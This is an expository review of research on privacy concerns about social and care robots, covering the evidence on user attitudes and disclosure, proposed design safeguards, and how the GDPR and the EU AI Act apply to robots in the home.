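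The high-risk description lowered intention to use the robot by about half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. This estimate comes from the standardized coefficient, which was −0.25. With half the participants in each group, group membership has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard deviation of intention must have been about 0.65 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.3, twice the 0.65 drop in intention.

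Each extra point on the social influence scale, which measured perceived support from friends and other important people, went with 0.54 points more intention to use a robot. The high-risk description therefore made as much difference as a drop of about 1.2 points in that support (0.65 / 0.54), slightly more than the step from "agree" to the middle of the scale. Trust and a favourable opinion of robots also went with higher intention, and the whole model explained 62 percent of the variation in intention.

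### Why the two results differ

Everyone in the survey considered the same robots, so differences in concern came from the respondents, whereas in the experiment they came from the robot. People who worry about privacy could be as keen on robots in general as other people are, while both groups reject a robot that breaks privacy law. The experiment therefore does not refute the survey. It tests whether a worse product puts people off, which is more useful for a manufacturer to know.

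The experiment also supports a causal claim better than the survey does. People in the survey who worried about privacy may have differed from the rest in ways that made robots more attractive to them, which could have hidden a deterrent effect. Random assignment in the experiment evens out such differences between the groups on average.

The experiment also made privacy hard to miss, since much of what participants read about MIMO was about privacy. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux acknowledge that real buyers will probably not have such concise information. A buyer who has to piece it together from several companies' terms may never learn which kind of robot is on offer. The 0.65 points are therefore an estimate of the effect on people who know about the risks, and the effect in a shop could be much smaller.

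It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to privacy, because the two versions of MIMO differed in legality and security too. A person might reject an unlawful robot because they think its manufacturer is careless, or an insecure one because they fear burglars. Of the three kinds of privacy concern, social concern differed most between the groups, and the 2020 survey had measured it with questions about identity theft, hacking and stalking. Security may therefore have mattered a lot, although the margins of error overlap. Separating these causes would require changing one feature at a time, for instance by describing a lawful and secure robot that still analyses its owner's voice.

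The statistical adjustment is also a problem, because participants answered the questions about trust after reading about MIMO. If the high-risk text lowered their trust in the robot and this made them less willing to use it, holding trust constant removes part of the text's effect. The same applies to social influence, because people may expect their friends to disapprove of a badly protected robot. The full effect is probably larger than 0.65, though this kind of adjustment can also bias an estimate in the other direction. Comparing the two groups' average intentions without adjustment would have avoided the problem, but Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux report only the adjusted figure.

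Neither study involved a real robot, a price or a purchase. People give up nothing by ticking "agree" on a questionnaire, and a robot that sounds appealing in a description may be less appealing after a month at home.

### Why worried people may still want a robot

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in March and April 2024. They described a robot that combined the features of five products on sale and falsely told participants that a company was developing it. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

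About half of the participants raised privacy concerns about the robot's audio and video recording, yet most had little or no concern about buying one for themselves. Some had given up on keeping their data private. One participant found the extent of data collection terrifying but called it "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies." Such resignation differs from the privacy calculus, because a resigned person has not judged the robot's benefits to be worth the loss of privacy. If every other device already collects the data, refusing the robot seems to protect little privacy. Resignation would also explain why institutional concern was so high in the 2016 survey yet did not predict intention to use a robot.

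Most participants did have concerns when they imagined buying the robot for a child. One mother worried that it would film her daughter changing clothes. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's surveys asked people about their own intentions, so they may understate how much privacy matters when someone decides for another person.

Few participants worried about the robot's ability to move around and map the home, which fits the low scores for physical privacy in 2016. One who did worry imagined the robot going through her purse to look at her credit cards, so her fear was about information. Bell and colleagues recruited only people who owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. Other people, who haven't already accepted similar products, may be more concerned.

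### Human-like design and the care setting

Jayaraman, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy and utility perceptions of social robots in healthcare*, tested whether a more human-like robot changes how people feel about privacy. The study had 239 participants and used several of Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's scales. Each participant imagined having had a stroke and watched animations of one robot in three scenes: checking patients in at a hospital, helping someone stand up in a hospital room, and supporting rehabilitation at home. The robot was the machine-like Moro, the moderately human-like Pepper or the very human-like Geminoid.

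The scene had a significant effect on privacy scores, but the robot's appearance had no significant effect on any of them. Physical privacy concern was highest at home, at 2.34, against 2.10 at check-in and 2.03 in the hospital room. Trust was also highest at home. These differences are small, and because the scenes varied in task as well as place, we can't attribute them to the home alone.

Despite this result, human-like design may still mislead people, as Snackbot's shape did. People who underestimate a robot's sensors have no reason to report more concern, so a survey that measures concern would not reveal their mistake.

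Jayaraman and colleagues also found that people with more overall privacy concern rated the robots as less useful, with a correlation of −0.49. This supports the doubt about the 2020 analysis, because holding perceived benefits constant may remove part of the effect of concern. However, Jayaraman and colleagues measured usefulness by asking whether a robot would still be useful after a failure, and in the hospital room the robot failed to catch a falling patient, which is not a breach of privacy.

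### What people tell a robot

The closest thing to evidence on behaviour comes from a science festival in Barcelona in 2023, where 113 visitors used the touchscreen of a robot called ARI. The robot recommended restaurants and offered to take a selfie with them. It also asked about things like their spending, allergies, companions' disabilities and social network use, and each question had a "No answer" option. Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues, in *How do people intend to disclose personal information to a social robot*, report that 111 of the 113 answered every question. Of the other two, one answered 18 of 23 and the other 21 of 22.

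In a questionnaire filled in after using the robot, only 6.2 percent of the visitors expressed a high intention to disclose personal information to it. Aryania and colleagues contrast this with the 98 percent who disclosed everything the robot asked for. The difference may not be a privacy paradox, because a questionnaire given afterwards cannot measure what the visitors had intended beforehand. Sixty percent were in the middle of the scale and had not ruled out disclosure. Some may also have understood "personal information" to mean something more sensitive than restaurant preferences.

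Stronger beliefs about risk went with a lower stated intention to tell a robot something (a path coefficient of −0.33), while trust, enjoyment and social influence went with a higher one. None of these attitudes could have predicted actual disclosure, because almost everyone disclosed everything. In the 2016 survey, by contrast, neither privacy concern nor trust predicted intention, but the intention measured there was to have a robot at home.

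About half of the visitors received a privacy warning before each of the most sensitive questions. Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues compare the two groups in *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information* (2025). The average intention to disclose was 4.11 on a seven-point scale with warnings and 4.17 without, and the difference was not significant. Everyone who received warnings answered every question.

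The results by type of question are hard to interpret. A person who answers everything should score 1 for every type, yet the averages for the most sensitive questions were 0.59 with warnings and 0.56 without. Perhaps the calculation included questions the robot skipped because of earlier answers. If so, the only significant difference, the warned group's lower score on the least sensitive questions, may have nothing to do with willingness to disclose.

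The visitors were volunteers who had signed a consent form and knew they were taking part in research, so they had more reason to trust ARI than a shopper would have to trust a robot in a mall. Still, the warnings did not reduce disclosure, even though it was high enough to fall considerably. Aryania and colleagues noticed that some participants ignored the warnings and answered quickly.

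## The design and legal safeguards they propose

Some people who used ARI ignored its privacy warnings, so robots also need protections that work even when users ignore notices. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux have proposed design and legal safeguards since 2015. They developed several with Fosch-Villaronga and the ethicist Heike Felzmann.

### Five pitfalls in a home care robot

In their 2015 paper, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux give engineers a list of five pitfalls that Scott Lederer and colleagues drew up in 2004 for designers of interactive systems. An engineer might use the list when designing a wheeled robot that reminds an elderly woman to take her pills, watches for falls with a camera and a microphone, and reports to a nurse.

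Two of the pitfalls would keep the patient from understanding the robot. Its designers might obscure potential information flows, meaning what the robot can record and pass on. To avoid this, they should show her what kinds of data it can collect, who may receive the data, where and for how long the company stores the data, and how likely the data are to leak. The designers might also obscure actual flows. If the robot sends the nurse a picture, the patient should notice then or soon afterwards, but she should not get so many messages that she stops paying attention.

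Another pitfall, emphasizing configuration over action, limits what a patient can do. Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz take this to mean that settings should be simple, and suggest that a toy robot ask, "May I know about your favorite music or is this too personal for you?" This is friendlier than a legal form, but it is still configuration, and a lonely person may find it hard to refuse a companion. A design based on action would let the patient close the bedroom door or cover the camera, and the robot would treat that as a refusal.

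Another pitfall is the lack of coarse control, such as a visible off switch. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux consider such a switch especially important for robots because robots can move. But if the only switch turns everything off, the patient loses fall detection whenever she uses it for privacy. They also mention switching off single functions, which suits her better. She could turn off the camera and the wheels but leave the microphone on so the robot can hear a call for help.

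The last pitfall is inhibiting existing practice. In their 2015 paper, Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz take this to mean that designers should follow established findings on human-robot interaction. That seems to miss the point, because the practices that matter are the users' own. People knock before entering a bedroom, and they can leave a phone call unanswered without explaining why. A robot inhibits these practices if it enters unannounced or tells the nurse that the patient is awake and ignoring her call.

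### Turning a legal principle into something to build

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux quote the observation that engineers "like to think in terms of buildable designs". Because a statutory term like "transparency" is not a design that engineers can build, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux recommend privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian promoted as Ontario's privacy commissioner. It means building privacy protection into a product from the start through technology, organisational measures such as support from management, and physical measures such as access controls.

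Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux split a principle into parts until each is specific enough to build. They break transparency down into stating which data the robot processes, when the server erases them, and how users can control the processing or object to it. For the care robot, this might produce requirements that an engineer can build and a tester can check: the robot names its active sensors when asked, the server erases audio within a day, and the patient can delete the last ten minutes by saying "forget that".

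A privacy impact assessment helps developers decide which requirements a robot needs. Before building it, they list the possible harms and weak points and choose protections against them. They can then use design patterns, which are reusable solutions that don't specify the details of implementation. The paper's examples are anonymization, data minimization, transparency and informed consent. Not every pattern suits every robot. If a robot alerts a nurse when a woman who lives alone falls, anonymization does little for her because the nurse has to know who fell. Data minimization works well, since the nurse doesn't need to know what she was saying at the time.

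Splitting a principle into separate requirements also has a drawback. A robot that advertises medicines to its patient could meet all three transparency requirements and still improperly use information from her care. The impact assessment therefore has to cover the robot's purpose as well as its components.

### Would an offline robot be enough?

In 2016, the technology scholar Bibi van den Berg proposed the more radical safeguard of not connecting robots to the internet at all. As Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux present her argument, a robot that stores what happens in a home is no more worrying than a human visitor, who also sees and remembers things. The danger comes from the internet connection, which gives outsiders a way to reach the data. Some nuclear power plants and water facilities already keep critical systems offline for this reason.

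Tamò-Larrieux and Lutz find the idea of keeping robots offline interesting but "impracticable", because they expect cloud robotics to help robots spread and because other household devices are going online too. These are predictions about the industry, and neither shows that an offline robot would protect privacy less well. A better objection is that a care robot needs a connection to call the nurse.

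The comparison with a visitor is also weak, because visitors forget and nobody can copy their memories. Keeping the robot offline prevents remote access, which is a large part of the problem, but a relative could still search its recordings for what the patient said about her will, and a repair technician or the next owner might find them too. The robot could also still roll into her bedroom.

Processing data on the robot is a possible compromise. In Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux's 2021 experiment, the privacy-friendly MIMO stored its data locally. Local storage alone is not enough to protect privacy if the robot still sends recordings away for analysis. A robot that also analyzed the data itself could examine a camera image, discard it and tell the nurse only that the patient had fallen.

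This would address most of van den Berg's concern, since no company would hold recordings from the bedroom. It would also weaken the 2016 reply, because a robot can download new skills without uploading what it has seen. But an intruder could still turn on the camera through the connection, and a software update could make the robot start sending recordings out. A stricter design would give the fall alarm its own link, which could carry a short message but not video.

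### Transparency and the people who need it

In *Robots and Transparency* (2019), Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux ask what information a robot's makers owe to whom. They note that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In computing, a process is transparent if users don't notice it, whereas the GDPR requires organisations to make data processing explicit. A care robot that people no longer notice may be transparent only in the computing sense.

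Different people also need different information. The patient may want to know why the robot entered the room, while a developer wants to find errors and a regulator needs a record to audit. A table that Felzmann and colleagues adapt from the researcher Adrian Weller lists further motives for the company that deploys a system, such as keeping people comfortable enough to continue using it or leading them to buy something. Explanations can therefore be a form of persuasion. A robot that says "You slept badly this week" may be giving the patient useful information or introducing an advertisement for sleeping pills.

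The evidence that transparency helps is mixed. Felzmann and colleagues cite one study in which it had little effect on how people assigned credit and blame, and another in which a warning did not change people's immediate judgments of a robot's competence. They also report that transparency can make people think worse of a robot, but the study they cite, by Petisca and colleagues, was about a robot's social and emotional behaviour.

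Kerstin Fischer, another researcher they cite, argues that transparency can make interaction less smooth by destroying the illusion that a robot resembles a person. This could help privacy, because the same illusion encourages patients to confide in the robot. Most of the research they review is about explaining what a robot does rather than where its data go, so it is weak evidence for or against privacy notices.

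Felzmann and colleagues end with a five-step checklist for developers:

1. Map the personal data from collection to erasure, and identify the legal duties.
2. Find out what each group of people needs to know.
3. Adapt the information to each group.
4. Test it with users.
5. Guide users to the transparency functions.

If the patient has dementia, the third step might lead to a short spoken reminder whenever the camera starts and a fuller written explanation for her daughter. The fourth step is the most valuable, because developers assess whether users understand the information as well as whether they like it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) has since introduced the first comprehensive scale for how transparent people perceive a robot to be. The scale helps in comparing designs, but a patient can find a robot transparent and still be wrong about who sees her pictures,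 so developers would have to test her knowledge separately.

### What experts recommended

In *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns* (2019), Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux report on four workshops they held at robotics conferences in Europe and Japan between 2015 and 2017. The 43 participants, including the three organizers, came from fields such as engineering, law, psychology and ethics. In two workshops, they discussed prepared cases involving an assistive robot for older adults, a robot for cognitive therapy and a flying care robot.

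Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues sort the concerns into five groups: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, robots' autonomy and agency, effects on employment, and the replacement of human contact. They do not rank the groups, so it is unclear which concern the workshop experts thought most serious.

The experts' privacy recommendations included collecting less data, using it only for the robot's main purpose, and making it easier for people to see and erase it. One organizer suggested detecting falls through vibrations in the floor instead of with a camera. This is among the best ideas in the paper because it protects the patient and her visitors without requiring them to do anything. But it gives the nurse less information, since a vibration cannot show whether the patient hit her head.

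Another suggestion came from South Korea, where phones make a noise when someone takes a picture. A robot could do the same. Lutz (2019) calls this "visceral notice" in *The key challenges of social robots*. The sound would warn a visiting child as well as the patient. But the participants knew of apps that silence the phones, and a robot that watches continuously would have to make noise all day, so people would stop noticing it.

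Consent was difficult even with trained staff present. In some group therapy sessions, only some of the children had their parents' permission for researchers to collect images and data. A robot with a camera would have to avoid recording the others, and the experts had no specific solution for this. They did propose "dynamic consent", in which the robot asks for consent more often and asks again when the purpose of the data processing changes.

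One participant thought people exaggerated the privacy problem. She said users could let robots collect everything, choose which data robots may collect and have them anonymize it immediately, or forbid all collection. She expected the second option to prevail.

The experts also wanted a government agency for robots, a seal for robots that comply with the law, and test areas like Japan's Tokku zones, where trials in realistic conditions inform policy. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call their work a position paper because they did not transcribe or systematically analyse the discussions and added their own views. Its recommendations are therefore best read as proposals to test rather than a measure of expert opinion.

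### What European law requires

The GDPR has made several of these proposals binding. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues observe that the GDPR's drafters were thinking mostly of web applications, cookies, profiling and automated decisions, so applying it to robots takes some interpretation.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR set out what controllers must tell people. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person concerned, for example when the care robot films the patient, and the controller must give the information at the time of collection. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, such as her doctor's files, and generally allows up to a month. Under both, the controller must state who it is, why it is processing the data, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. Article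 12 requires clear and plain language, particularly for children.

Article 25 covers data protection by design and by default. "By design" means that the controller must build in suitable protections when planning the processing and while carrying it out, taking account of the risks, the cost and the available technology. "By default" means that the standard settings may allow only the processing necessary for each purpose. This limits how much data the controller collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them. For example, a robot whose purpose is to give pill reminders should not, by default, archive conversations to improve speech recognition.

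Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux recommended impact assessments in 2015. Article 35 now requires them when processing is likely to create a high risk, such as when a company handles health data from thousands of patients.

These rules have a gap for robots that process data on board. Article 25 binds controllers, while the GDPR only encourages manufacturers to design for privacy. On-board processing is the design that best answers van den Berg, but it could free a manufacturer from both the Article 25 duty and the duty to appoint a data protection officer, because the company would never receive any recordings.

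The same gap affects bystanders. A care provider that operates the robot must inform visitors as well as the patient, but the GDPR does not specify how to do this when the camera moves from room to room. If the family bought the robot for purely household use, the GDPR generally does not apply to them, and there may be no one with a duty to inform a visiting child.

Valid consent is hard to obtain. Felzmann and colleagues use the standard from medical ethics. People must be free from coercion, be able to decide, receive understandable information, have a chance to take it in, and actively agree. A patient with dementia may be unable to meet this standard. However, consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data, and a hospital can often rely on the need to provide care instead. This spares the patient a decision she cannot make, but the robot may then record her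 without her agreement, so protective defaults matter even more.

Article 9 gives health data extra protection by forbidding their processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or treatment by professionals with a duty of secrecy. The patient's pulse is clearly health data, and a remark about a fall that the robot picks up over dinner probably is too, because it reveals something about her health. A companion robot can therefore hold medical information even if it wasn't designed for medicine. The law is clearer than contextual integrity about how to classify the remark, but it does not settle whether the robot should have been listening.

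Lutz and colleagues return to European law in their overview for Fortunati and Edwards's *De Gruyter Handbook of Robots in Society and Culture* (2024). They criticize research for putting data protection first, and the same criticism applies to the GDPR, which covers only personal data. Article 25 does not govern where a robot goes if the robot records nothing about anyone. But designers could extend the idea of protective defaults to movement, so that the robot stays out of the bedroom until the patient invites it in.

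The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of what the GDPR leaves out. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a care robot that exploited a patient's attachment to sell her a dangerous drug, but probably not one that persuaded her to buy vitamins.

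Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform everyone exposed to it, which would include the patient's visitors. The Act as adopted set these duties to begin in August 2026. They do not bind a family that uses a robot privately, so here too the visiting child is better protected from a care provider's robot than from a relative's.

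### Who does the work of protecting privacy

Many of these safeguards require the patient to act, for example by reading a notice, choosing a setting or renewing her consent. She may be ill, and she did not take on a care robot to manage its data. Felzmann and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call the mere acceptance of terms and conditions "ethically insufficient", because users often have little choice and the terms are long but vague about what matters most. They propose adapting the information to what each person needs and wants to know, which reduces the reading but still leaves the patient to make the decisions.

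Dynamic consent could make the burden of consent worse. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux warned in 2015 that people get used to agreeing, and a robot that asks more often reinforces that habit. It would be better to ask only when something important changes, such as who receives the recordings.

Giving users choices has benefits, but the resulting sense of control can also lead them to reveal more. Bielefeld University summarizes an experiment by Stapels, Penner and colleagues in which people liked a robot more, and were more willing to discuss personal topics with it, when they chose its privacy settings themselves than when the settings were preset. A manufacturer could therefore offer plenty of settings and end up with more sensitive data than before.

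A relative could take over some of the work of managing a robot's privacy. Horstmann, Diekmann and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Designing Privacy-Compliant Social Robots for Use in Private Households*, outline a companion app for this, and a daughter could use such an app on her mother's behalf. This would also give her power over her mother's privacy, which is a risk if her mother wants privacy from her.

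The safeguards that require the least from patients are floor sensors, on-board processing and protective defaults. A compliance seal would also help, because independent testers could check what patients cannot. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that robots that learn become unique products, which makes them difficult to certify. A seal that covers only which sensors a robot has and where it can send recordings might avoid much of this problem. Learning may change how the robot talks to its patient, but it need not change those features. Testers could certify them and check them again after each software update.
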